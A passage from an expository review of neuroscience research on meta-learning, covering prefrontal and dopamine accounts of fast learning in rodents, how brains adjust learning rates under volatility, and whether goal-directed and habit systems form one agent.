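
Hattori's mice practised the same task throughout, whereas Harlow's monkeys kept meeting new problems. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022) came closer to Harlow's design in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, where nine mice worked through ten problems. In each problem, a mouse poked its nose into one port to start a trial and then chose between two others, one of which usually gave a reward. Soon after the mouse reached 75 per cent correct choices, the better and worse ports swapped. After ten reversals, the mouse moved on to a new problem with the ports in different places.

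The mice needed fewer trials to adjust to reversals on later problems than on earlier ones. They took many reversals to learn the new sequence of pokes on the early problems, but by the end of training they learned it within one.

Samborska and colleagues then recorded 556 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of four mice and 345 in the hippocampus of three others. Many prefrontal neurons kept the same role when the ports moved. One, for example, fired at the port that started the trial, wherever that port was. Hippocampal neurons more often responded to a particular place or changed their responses completely in a new problem. Signals for the option the mouse currently favoured also carried over between problems better in the prefrontal cortex than in the hippocampus.

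Signals like these could help an animal reuse a way of learning, because "the port that has been giving rewards" means the same thing in every layout. But the recordings began after the mice had stopped improving from one problem to the next, so they show what neurons do in trained animals but not how the neurons came to do it. The researchers did not interfere with either area, which leaves open whether the mice relied on these signals.

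### Rats that expect a patch to refill

In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) followed prefrontal neurons while a new way of learning developed. Four rats looked for sweetened milk in a maze with three patches of two ports each. Each port had a basic reward probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A rat never got a reward for visiting the same port twice in a row, so to keep getting rewards within a patch it had to alternate between the two ports.

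For the first week or two, staying in a patch did not lower its chances of reward. Then the researchers introduced depletion, so that if a rat stayed in a patch, the reward probability of the port it had visited fell for its next visit there, and kept falling until the rat went to another patch, which restored it. The paper gives the cut as 80 per cent, but in its model of the rats' behaviour the true depletion factor is 0.8, where 1 means no depletion. That implies a cut of 20 per cent, which would take a port from 0.8 to 0.64 rather than to 0.16. Each rat completed about 9,500 trials.

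On the first day with the new rule, the rats tended to stay until the rewards ran out. By days five to seven, they often left the best patch early, made a short visit to a poorer one and then went back. They commonly went back even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them. A learner that only raises its estimate of whichever patch has just rewarded it would tend to stay there.

Sun and colleagues used the activity of 70 to 500 neurons at a time to estimate what they call switch value, which measures how attractive it is to leave the current patch. On the first day, this value was only slightly lower when a rat re-entered a patch than when it had last left it. In later sessions, it was much lower on re-entry in three of the four rats. This difference appeared before the rats could find out whether the port would give a reward, so their prefrontal activity had come to reflect an expectation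 that the patch had refilled.

The effect of reward also changed. Early on, a reward in a newly entered patch lowered the switch value, as expected if the reward made staying more attractive. Later, the value rose after a reward, consistent with the animal expecting the patch to run down soon. On average, single neurons signalled value about as strongly as before, but activity across the population changed over time in a different way.

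The switch values used to train the decoding program came from the behavioural model, which includes the depletion rule. Sun and colleagues trained the program only on trials in which rats did not change patch, so that the reset could not simply come from the model. Their results show that prefrontal activity and the rats' strategy changed together. Because they did not test plasticity directly or silence the neurons, we cannot tell whether changes in prefrontal synapses produced the new strategy.

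### Learning which computations to run

An animal may also learn what to consider before choosing. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extends the prefrontal model to cover this. Its network can either commit to an option or take a "mental action", such as considering one of the options again. A mental action returns a noisy estimate of that option's value but slightly reduces the reward. Through reward-driven training, the network learns when another mental action is worth the lost reward and which option to reconsider. After training, it makes these choices with its weights frozen.

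Chen and colleagues compared the network with existing recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques choosing between two pictures. In both, the activity alternated between representing the value of one picture and the value of the other. It spent more time representing the option that was later chosen, and it switched more often before mistakes. In a second set of recordings, the value of the first picture a monkey looked at appeared in the activity before the value of the second, and the network showed the same order.

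The match in order is weak evidence, because the researchers made the network sample one option and then the other. The pattern of alternation is more informative, since they did not specify how often the network should switch. But the network's resemblance to the recordings doesn't show that reward trained the monkeys' brains in the same way, and other networks might produce the same patterns.

### Does the cortex learn from reward or from prediction?

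In the main rival account, prefrontal activity also carries fast learning, but the explanation of what trains it is different. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, studied mice on a version of the two-step task in which the mice first chose left or right and then reached one of two states, an upper or a lower reward port.

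Because the two ports' chances of giving a reward always changed in opposite directions, a mouse could treat the task as having one hidden state, namely which port was currently good. The dopamine recordings suggest the mice did this. After a reward at the upper port, the dopamine response was smaller if the next trial led to the lower port, even though nothing had happened there. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* describes a similar effect in mice whose dopamine responses to ambiguous rewards fitted a model in which the animals first infer which hidden state they are in.

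Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then changed the dopamine signal. In seven mice, they used light to activate dopamine neurons when the mouse learned whether it would get a reward. Neither this nor inhibiting the neurons in another seven mice affected the next choice. By their calculations, the results were about 21 times as likely if activation had no effect as if it acted like a reward, and the corresponding figure for inhibition was about 16. The light did work, since activating the neurons just after a left or right choice made the mouse more likely to repeat that choice.

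They explain this with a model of two connected networks. A recurrent network, representing the cortex, learns to predict what the animal will observe next. A second network, representing the basal ganglia, learns from reward prediction errors which action to take in each situation. After training, with the weights fixed, a reward affects the next choice by changing the cortical network's activity, which tracks which port is currently good. A burst of dopamine at the outcome strengthens only the action just taken, such as poking the upper port, and does not affect whether the animal goes left or right on the next trial.

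This model differs from Wang and colleagues' theory mainly in that the cortex learns from errors in predicting observations rather than from reward prediction errors. The results of blocking plasticity in Hattori's mice fit both accounts, because the block kept synapses from strengthening regardless of which signal triggered the change. A network trained only to predict when milk will appear could also learn that patches refill, as Sun's rats did. The accounts differ most clearly about patterns that never affect reward. A cortex trained by prediction should learn these patterns, but reward alone would not train it to.

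Wang and colleagues also proposed a second role for dopamine, as a quick signal to the prefrontal network. A false signal shifted their simulated network's choices but not those of these mice, perhaps because the mice also heard a sound announcing each outcome and could taste the water.

### Learning in the striatum and other areas

Fast learning could instead happen through changes in synapses in the striatum, in line with the standard dopamine account. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* places these changes at recently active inputs to neurons with D1 receptors, one of the main types of dopamine receptor. Hattori's block would not have affected these synapses. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex could still disrupt choices if the striatum needed information from it.

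Blanco-Pozo's results count against this explanation for the two-step task but not for simpler ones. In a control test, their mice chose between a left and a right port and learned the outcome immediately. Inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome did make the mice less likely to repeat the choice in this test. Hattori's task has the same simple form, so striatal learning remains possible there.

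This learning may also be spread over several brain areas. In *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, researchers used ultrasound to temporarily disrupt parts of macaques' brains during reversal tasks. Disrupting the dorsomedial frontal cortex, the thalamus or the hippocampus made the monkeys do worse, in different ways. Wang and colleagues' theory includes the thalamus, but not the hippocampus, in the prefrontal network.

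### Disputes over the dopamine signal

The theory that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex assumes that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues proposed a different account of what dopamine signals, called ANCCR. In ANCCR, as in the model that Burke and colleagues used, the animal looks back from each reward to the cues before it.

Researchers have tried to separate the two accounts by adding extra rewards. If a tone predicts water and the experimenter starts giving water at other times too, the mouse's response to the tone weakens. Qian and colleagues found that it weakens more when the extra water comes without warning than when another cue comes before it. They argued that this favours prediction errors over ANCCR, because the second cue makes the extra water predictable. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that this conclusion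 is premature. Mice may partly treat the two cues as the same, so that every reward still follows "a cue" and the original association lasts longer. If so, ANCCR can also explain the result.

Dopamine may also carry different signals in different parts of the striatum. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly low or high. In the lower front part of the striatum, dopamine behaved much like a reward prediction error. At the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to reward. This response shrank as the mice learned which movement went with which sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. The researchers call it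 an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it.

Mice that lost the dopamine neurons supplying the tail of the striatum before training learned more slowly and never did as well as other mice. Triggering dopamine there when a mouse moved in response to a sound made it more likely to repeat that movement, but triggering it at the outcome had no such effect. A signal like this strengthens whatever an animal keeps doing, good or bad, so in the researchers' model, reward prediction errors elsewhere must first establish useful actions.

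In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats' striatum also reflected errors in predicting neutral cues, before those cues were linked to reward. This blurs the contrast between a cortex that dopamine trains and one that learns by prediction. If similar signals reach the prefrontal cortex, dopamine could help train it to predict, but Costa and colleagues recorded only in the striatum.

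### Does dopamine do the training?

None of these experiments shows that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to become a second learner. Hattori, Samborska and Sun did not change dopamine. Hattori and colleagues suggest that the part of the brain that evaluates how well the current strategy is working may lie outside the orbitofrontal cortex, perhaps in the striatum or among the midbrain's dopamine neurons, but they did not test this.

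Blanco-Pozo and colleagues changed dopamine only after four to six weeks of training, when the mice already knew the task. By then, the slow learning that the theory attributes to dopamine would mostly have finished. Greenstreet and colleagues removed dopamine neurons before training, but these neurons projected to the tail of the striatum and signalled movement.

*Role of dopamine D2 receptors in optimizing choice strategy* (Kwak, Huh and colleagues, 2014) provides suggestive evidence from mice that lacked D2 receptors, the other main type of dopamine receptor. These mice did progressively worse as reversals became more frequent, and even long training did not bring them up to normal on a bandit task with changing payouts. Mice without D1 receptors had only minor difficulties. This shows that dopamine matters for coping with frequent change. But the mice lacked the receptor both while learning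 a task and while performing it, so we cannot tell which of the two needed dopamine.

A decisive experiment would disturb dopamine signals to the prefrontal cortex only while animals were first learning how a type of task works, then restore normal signalling and test how quickly the animals learn new problems. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, they should still learn slowly at first, because the prefrontal connections that support fast learning would not have formed.

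## How does the brain adjust its own speed of learning?

With weeks of practice, the mice in Hattori and colleagues' experiment came to rely more on their last few rewards. We can describe this change as a rise in the learning rate α, which sets how far a single outcome moves an estimate. Engineers often choose α by hand when they build a learning program. No one does this for an animal, and the best value depends on how noisy and changeable its surroundings are.

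### Why no single learning rate is enough

Suppose that pressing a button produces food 75 per cent of the time, and an animal updates its estimate V of this chance with the rule V ← V + α(r − V), where α is the learning rate and r is 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, gives the rule of thumb that such a learner averages over roughly its last 1/α outcomes. The estimate is typically wrong by about 0.25 when α = 0.5, which averages over two outcomes, and by about 0.07 when α = 0.05, which averages over 20.

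Now suppose the chance switches between 80 and 20 per cent every 30 presses. When it drops to 20 per cent, both learners start from an estimate of 0.8. The learner with α = 0.5 will on average be down to 0.35 after two presses. The learner with α = 0.05 will on average need 14 presses to get below 0.5, so for nearly half the time until the next switch it expects the button to work more often than not. The lower rate, which was better when the chance was stable, is much worse here.

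### The Kalman gain

If a learner knows how uncertain its estimate is and how noisy its observations are, there is a formula for the best rate:

α = U / (U + N)

Here U is the variance of the learner's estimate (roughly, the square of how far off it is likely to be), and N is the variance of the noise in a single observation. Engineers call this ratio the Kalman gain. It is exactly optimal when the uncertainty and the noise both follow bell curves. Each observation reduces U to (1 − α)U. If the quantity being estimated drifts, the drift adds variance D to U before the next observation.

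Suppose a bird visits a bush every day and estimates the bush's average daily crop of berries. The bird's first guess is typically off by two berries, so U = 4, and each day's crop typically differs from the average by two berries, so N = 4. In the stable case the average never changes, while in the volatile case it drifts by about 1.4 berries a day, so D = 2.

| Day | U, stable bush | α, stable bush | U, volatile bush | α, volatile bush |
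|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.50 |

If the bird expects 10 berries on day 10 and finds 14, it should raise its estimate to about 10.4 at the stable bush, but to 12 at the volatile one. Unlike more change, more noise lowers the learning rate. With N = 16, the rate on the first day would be 4/20 = 0.2.

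The formula takes N and D as given, but a real animal has to estimate them. This is difficult because a surprising crop might come from noise or a real change, and only a longer record can show which is more likely.

### Four chemicals and four settings

In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the brain adjusts settings like these with neuromodulators. The neurons that release these chemicals sit in a few small areas but send fibres to much of the brain, so they could change a setting across many regions at once.

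| Neuromodulator | What it controls, according to Doya | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | Drives learning (strictly a signal, not a setting) |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Sets how far ahead the learner looks: about 10 steps when γ = 0.9, about 100 when γ = 0.99 |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Sets how strictly the learner picks the best option: with values of 1 and 0.5, it picks the better one 62 per cent of the time when β = 1 and 99 per cent when β = 10 |
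| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Sets how far each outcome moves an estimate |

The chapter from OIST, where Doya works, reviews what happened to the proposal. The idea about serotonin led to a series of experiments. Some serotonin neurons fire more while rats wait for food or water, and several laboratories found that activating these neurons with light makes animals more willing to wait. But the same neurons also seem to matter for switching choices when rewards change, and in a 2021 model, serotonin helps adjust the learning rate, the job Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. The evidence on noradrenaline is also complicated. Researchers have suggested that short bursts of activity in noradrenaline neurons help an animal choose the best response, while steady activity encourages it to explore.

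### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

In *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, Yu and Dayan (2005) address the problem of telling noise from change. Someone who follows the weather forecast knows that it is sometimes wrong, so one wrong forecast is no reason to ignore the next. Yu and Dayan call this known unreliability expected uncertainty, and propose that acetylcholine signals it. But if El Niño makes the forecasts much less reliable, the person should look at the clouds instead. They call this kind of change unexpected uncertainty, and think noradrenaline signals it.

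In their model, a learner should conclude that the situation has changed if

NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

where ACh is the estimated chance that a cue will be wrong even when nothing has changed, and NE is the estimated probability that the cue no longer applies. If the cue is normally wrong 1 per cent of the time, the learner should give it up once the probability of a change passes about 2 per cent. If it is normally wrong 30 per cent of the time, the threshold is 37.5 per cent. High acetylcholine therefore makes the learner slower to conclude that the world has changed.

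Yu and Dayan supported this with earlier experiments. Animals respond faster to a target when a cue has correctly shown where it will appear. Nicotine, which imitates acetylcholine, reduced this advantage, and scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine, increased it. In another experiment, rats in a maze had to stop relying on spatial cues and follow visual ones. A drug that raises noradrenaline helped them switch sooner. Yu and Dayan think noradrenaline makes animals readier to conclude that something has changed, rather than faster at learning in general. This readiness is a disadvantage when nothing has changed.

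Later drug studies in people partly agree. In *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, researchers blocked noradrenaline, acetylcholine or dopamine receptors in a study of 128 healthy volunteers. They concluded that noradrenaline affects learning about unexpected changes and that acetylcholine affects whether people attribute a surprise to chance or to a new situation. *The Computational, Pharmacological, and Physiological Determinants of Sensory Learning under Uncertainty* reports that propranolol, which blocks some noradrenaline receptors, made people slower to update their beliefs.

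Good evidence supports Doya's general idea that neuromodulators adjust how the brain learns, but not his matching of one chemical to one setting. Yu and Dayan's distinction has better support than that matching. The drug studies cannot show where or how the adjustment happens, because a swallowed drug acts throughout the brain and researchers infer learning rates by fitting a model to people's responses.

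### Volatility and the cingulate cortex

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people change their learning rate when the world becomes less stable. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, knowing how many points each would earn if correct. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 per cent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80 per cent of the time, but the more likely colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first.

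People gave new outcomes more weight in the volatile phase. Their learning rates were close to those of a Bayesian program that estimated both the chance of each colour and how quickly that chance was changing. The program also predicted people's choices better than simple models did, even when Behrens and colleagues fitted those models with a separate learning rate for each person in each phase.

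In a second experiment, 18 people did a shorter version in a brain scanner. When an outcome appeared, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the program's estimate of volatility. People with a stronger effect also had higher learning rates on average. Ten other explanations, such as the size of the prediction error, did not account for the signal. But the change in learning rate between phases was only a trend in the scanner, where there were fewer trials. The correlation also doesn't show that the cingulate cortex calculates the volatility, since it might only use an estimate that comes from elsewhere. *An insula-frontostriatal network mediates flexible cognitive control* describes signals in the anterior insula and several other areas that track how quickly the demands of a task are changing.

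People do not always adjust their learning rate to match the Kalman gain. According to *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, they learn faster when rewards vary less, as they should. But in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, volatility raised the rate of learning from good outcomes only when there was little noise, and more noise raised that rate instead of lowering it.

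Wang and colleagues simulated the volatility experiment with their prefrontal network. They trained it on episodes with different levels of volatility, to stand in for the experience that people bring to the laboratory, and then froze its weights. Like the human participants, the network learned faster in the volatile phases. About 37 per cent of its units tracked the volatility. In this simulation, the network's own learning rate was thousands of times higher than the rate used to train it, but the comparison is loose because the first rate describes changes in choices and the second describes changes in weights.

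This network developed its own mechanism for adjusting its learning rate, without anyone building one in, because a learner that adjusts its rate earns more reward when volatility varies. A brain could therefore acquire this ability through ordinary reward-driven training, without a chemical dedicated to it. The drug studies suggest that neuromodulators are involved, but these chemicals could be part of a mechanism that training has shaped.

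### Dopamine and the size of each update

In the standard account, dopamine signals the error in an animal's prediction of reward, and so determines whether a behaviour becomes more or less likely. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine can instead determine how much the animal learns from an error carried by another signal.

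Their mice heard a tone and got a drop of sweetened water 1.5 seconds after it began, whatever they did. With practice they collected the water faster, partly because they started licking before it arrived. In the researchers' model, the error depends on how quickly the mouse collects the water compared with what it expected. Chance variation tends to make the result slightly worse than expected when the mouse has licked in advance, because it is already doing about as well as it can, and better than expected when it hasn't.

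Giving a mouse extra dopamine can test whether dopamine sets the learning rate or signals the error. Suppose the mouse has licked early, the error is −0.1 and the learning rate is 0.2, so its tendency to lick early changes by −0.02. If dopamine sets the rate, enough extra dopamine to double the rate would change the tendency by −0.04, and the mouse should end up licking early less often. If dopamine signals the error, extra dopamine would make the error more positive, and the mouse should lick early more often.

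Coddington and colleagues used light to roughly double the natural dopamine response to the water. Five mice received the extra dopamine only on trials when they had licked in advance, and six received it only on trials when they had not. The first group developed less advance licking than the second, as the researchers expected if dopamine sets the rate of learning. But four other mice that received a much stronger and longer stimulation after advance licking licked in advance more, as if the dopamine were an error signal. Researchers often use stimulation of this strength, so some of the evidence that dopamine acts as an error signal may come from unnaturally large dopamine signals.

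The groups were small and the experiment used only one kind of task. Coddington and colleagues also think dopamine may both set the learning rate and carry error signals. If it only set the rate, the prefrontal theory would need another signal to determine the direction in which synapses change.

A study of the stimulant methamphetamine gives weaker evidence about people. Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025), in *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, gave 94 people 20 milligrams of the drug in one session and a placebo in another. The participants had to learn which symbols were worth gambling on, and the right answers changed every 30 to 35 trials. The drug did not significantly raise their scores overall. Among the half who had done worse in an earlier session without the drug, correct choices in the later trials after each change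 rose from 69 to 74 per cent. The researchers' model suggests that the drug helped people disregard misleading outcomes when rewards were less predictable. Methamphetamine raises both dopamine and noradrenaline, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

### Fast adjustment and remembered rates

People in the volatility experiment might have adjusted their learning rate afresh in each phase, or they might have learned which rate suits which situation. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2026) designed a game to distinguish these possibilities. Players dropped a cage to catch crabs at six places around an island. On each visit, the crabs appeared around a new centre, which players had to work out from the crabs' positions.

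At two of the places, the centre varied widely from visit to visit (a standard deviation of 18.75 per cent of the screen's width), but the crabs appeared close to it (6.25 per cent). The best learning rate for the first observation, the Kalman gain, is 18.75² / (18.75² + 6.25²) = 0.9, so a player should move the cage 90 per cent of the way to where the crabs had just appeared. At two other places the standard deviations were swapped, and the best rate was 0.1. The swap left the first crabs of a visit equally scattered at both kinds of place, so if players moved the cage further at one kind after seeing them, they must have remembered something from earlier visits.

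They did move it further where the best rate was high in both experiments, which had 50 and 53 people. In the second experiment, this difference clearly grew with practice. Players also lowered their learning rate within each visit, as the Kalman filter does, but the rate levelled off at about 0.3. After nine observations, the best rate would have been about 0.11 at the first kind of place and 0.06 at the second, so players kept overreacting to noise.

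Simoens and colleagues got the best fit from a model in which players start with a remembered learning rate for each place, then raise or lower it according to the size of recent errors. But in the second experiment, this model fit only slightly better than one with the same starting rate everywhere. Brain scans from that experiment showed that activity patterns in the central orbitofrontal cortex came to reflect which learning rate a place required. The patterns appeared when players saw where they were going to fish, before any crabs appeared. They might represent the learning rate itself or the features of the place that make that rate suitable.

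### Does adjusting its own learning make something more of an agent?

A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees, and a second thermostat can lower the first one's setting whenever the rest of the building is warm. Together they cope with more situations than the first could alone. But the second, like the first, only senses a temperature and changes something in response. If one thermostat has no desire for a warm room, adding a second, or a third to control the second, doesn't create that desire, and the thermostat at the top still follows a rule it didn't set.

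The same is true of some systems that adjust their own learning. In a Kalman filter, one formula sets the learning rate and another updates the uncertainty that the rate depends on. Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks, likewise adjusts the size of its own steps by a fixed formula. We also don't need to think of the cingulate cortex or the dopamine neurons as an agent that manages the rest of the brain, since they could work like the second thermostat.

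It makes more difference how the system came to adjust its learning in this way.

| Kind of regulation | Example | Where the way of adjusting comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A Kalman filter | A designer or natural selection |
| Learned | The prefrontal network in the volatility simulation | Earlier learning from reward |
| Deliberate | A student who decides to spread revision over several weeks | The student's own reasoning about how they learn |

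The prefrontal network learns faster in volatile periods because this brought it more reward in training. It therefore learned to make these adjustments through a process sensitive to later consequences, which Butlin requires of an agent. The adjustments also depend less on its designers and more on its own experience, which Räz would count in its favour. But DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, passes Butlin's test although its programmers chose its learning rate. By Butlin's standard, then, a system can be an agent without adjusting its own learning, and when the adjustment does count towards agency, it counts because the system learned it from its consequences.

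Deliberate regulation requires learners to think of their own learning as something they can change. The mice that Burke and colleagues trained learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart, but they did not have to know anything about spacing to benefit from it. A student who spreads out revision to pass an exam is changing their own learning on purpose, and can drop the plan if the exam is cancelled. Wang includes this ability to monitor and improve one's own learning among the more abstract forms of human meta-learning. The student's plan is good evidence of agency because the student represents a goal and chooses a means to it, but the same is true of someone planning a holiday.

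Learned regulation can be hard to tell from deliberate regulation. The instructions for the crab game told players that the groups of crabs might differ in size and that they should keep track of where they were, so some players may have deliberately worked out a strategy for each place. Researchers could test this by telling players, as they arrive at a familiar place, that the crabs there are now much more scattered around their centre. Players who were choosing deliberately could respond less to the first crabs they saw, while players relying on a learned habit would need further visits to adjust.

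## If several learning systems share a brain, is there still one agent?

Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal is pursuing a goal or following a learned habit. The results suggest that at least two learning systems can control the same movement, and these systems sometimes favour different actions.

### Outcome devaluation

The test is called outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with nausea. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, but pressing no longer delivers pellets, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing brings food it doesn't want.

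An action is goal-directed if it depends on what outcome the animal expects and how much it now wants that outcome. A habit is triggered by the situation, regardless of what the outcome is now worth. After moderate training, rats press less for food that has been devalued, but after very long training they often keep pressing, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe a second test, in which the food keeps its value but pressing no longer produces it. Goal-directed pressing should fall here too.

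Fullness alone could make an animal press less. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controlled for this by giving mice either the flavour of drink they had worked for or a different one before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after the other one.

Rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, so long training doesn't always produce a habit. Goal-directed control doesn't always come first, either. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats reduced their pressing for devalued food after 16 training sessions, but not after two or eight.

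Brain damage can impair one kind of control and spare the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, learn to press almost normally but stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes pressing insensitive to devaluation even after moderate training.

### Which system gets control?

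In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain uses whichever system is less uncertain about an action's value. The model-based system, in the prefrontal cortex, calculates the value when needed by tracing the action's likely consequences step by step (for example, pressing a lever delivers a pellet, and going to the tray retrieves it). The model-free system, in the striatum, stores a single number for each action, with no record of which food the action brings.

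The model-based system makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact about the food immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it. But each step of its calculation adds some error. The stored value avoids that error but takes more experience to become accurate. The invented figures below show how control could shift between the two systems. Uncertainty is the variance of each system's estimate.

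| Action | Rewards so far | Model-based uncertainty | Model-free uncertainty | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the lever | 10 | 0.020 | 0.035 | Model-based |
| Pressing the lever | 100 | 0.014 | 0.010 | Model-free |
| Going to the food tray | 100 | 0.007 | 0.010 | Model-based |

Suppose that after 100 rewards both systems assign pressing a value of 0.8, and the experimenter then devalues the food. The model-based value falls to 0.1 at once, while the stored model-free value stays at 0.8 until the rat presses and gets the unwanted food. The model-free system controls pressing at this stage, so the rat keeps pressing. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so the model-based calculation adds less error and the model-based system keeps control. This fits some evidence that visits to the tray remain sensitive to devaluation after long training. When there are two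 actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each action, which also favours the model-based system.

Daw and colleagues wanted to explain the overall pattern and did not fit their model closely to the data. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* offers a rival account based on the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) found evidence for such arbitration in people, reported in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*. Activity in two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the inferior lateral and frontopolar areas, reflected how reliable each system's predictions were and how the two compared. Signals linking these areas to regions that carry model-free values also changed with the degree of model-based control. Lee and colleagues suggest that the arbitrator works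 by holding back the model-free system.

*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) adds causal evidence. Disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people's choices more model-free. But disrupting either an arbitrator or the model-based system itself could have this effect. The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, may also matter. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* reanalysed data from monkeys that could learn either which picture or which movement brought a reward. Damage to the amygdala seemed to impair the shift towards whichever kind of learning suited the task.

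Since the arbitrator only has to compare two uncertainties, it need be no more of an agent than a thermostat that controls another thermostat.

### The difficulty of producing habits in people

If people's brains work like rats' brains, long practice should make people less sensitive to devaluation too. One experiment found this in 2009, but de Wit and colleagues failed to find it in five experiments. In one of the five, volunteers learned to press foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, with either two or 33 practice trials for each warning signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Extra practice did not make people more likely to keep responding to the signal for that wrist.

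In another experiment, people pressed keys to earn M&Ms and popcorn. One group averaged about 2,100 presses in one day, and the other about 11,400 over three days. Both groups then ate as much as they wanted of one snack. Pressing for that snack fell by 1.1 presses per second in the first group and 1.65 in the second, so the longer training had not produced a stronger habit.

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed the link between action and reward instead. During training, pressing a key earned coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, not pressing earned coins with probability 0.9, so it was better to stop pressing. In the first of three experiments, people practised four times as much with one shape on the screen as with another. They went from about 0.9 presses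 per second to about 0.4 for both shapes.

Later work suggests that people do form habits but can usually override them. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (Oh and Collins, 2025), volunteers practised moving an orange figure through a maze for 200 or 600 trials. They then learned to move a blue figure, for which two of the keys were swapped. In the test, those who had practised longer slipped back to the old keys more often, mostly in the first second and a half of each trial. People usually corrected themselves, and by the end of the trial the difference between the groups had largely gone.

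People were less sensitive to devaluation after longer training on the phone-based task in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*. However, those who used the app most were more likely to remain goal-directed. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that some apparent habits in earlier experiments arose because the experimenters had not reduced the reward's value enough. If so, some of the people who kept pressing still wanted the reward.

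### Are the two systems really separate?

Daw, Niv and Dayan treated the two systems as strictly separate only to keep their model simple. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) tested the separation with the two-step task. Activity in the lower part of the striatum reflected both model-based and model-free predictions, in proportions that matched people's choices. If the systems were separate, this activity should have followed only model-free prediction errors.

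The link between habits and model-free learning is also uncertain. A model-free learner responds to how much reward an action has brought. But Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found that choices made more often became stronger habits, and that these habits had little to do with value. The dopamine signal that Greenstreet and colleagues recorded at the tail of the mouse striatum could support such learning, because it strengthens whatever movements the animal repeats. A habit system that learns this way would repeat actions without pursuing reward.

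*Hierarchical Action Control* proposes that goal-directed actions and habits work together as well as compete. For example, someone may decide to make tea because they want some, then fill the kettle and reach for a cup out of habit. Some psychologists reject the division into two systems altogether. *Associations do not energize behavior* describes experiments in which habitual responses appeared only while people had a relevant goal, and a review that concluded that supposedly purposeless habits were driven by goals.

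These disputes make it harder to treat "the habit system" as a second agent inside the animal. But the damage experiments show that the same action can depend on different circuits at different stages of training.

### Minsky's society

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described the mind as a large collection of simple parts, which he called agents. In his main example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on others that choose a place for the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. Adding a block requires other agents, which find a block, pick it up and put it in place.

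Agents can also conflict. Minsky proposed that a long conflict among an agent's subordinates weakens that agent against its rivals. For example, Builder and Wrecker both belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. If Builder and Wrecker keep interfering with each other, Play weakens and the child goes off to eat.

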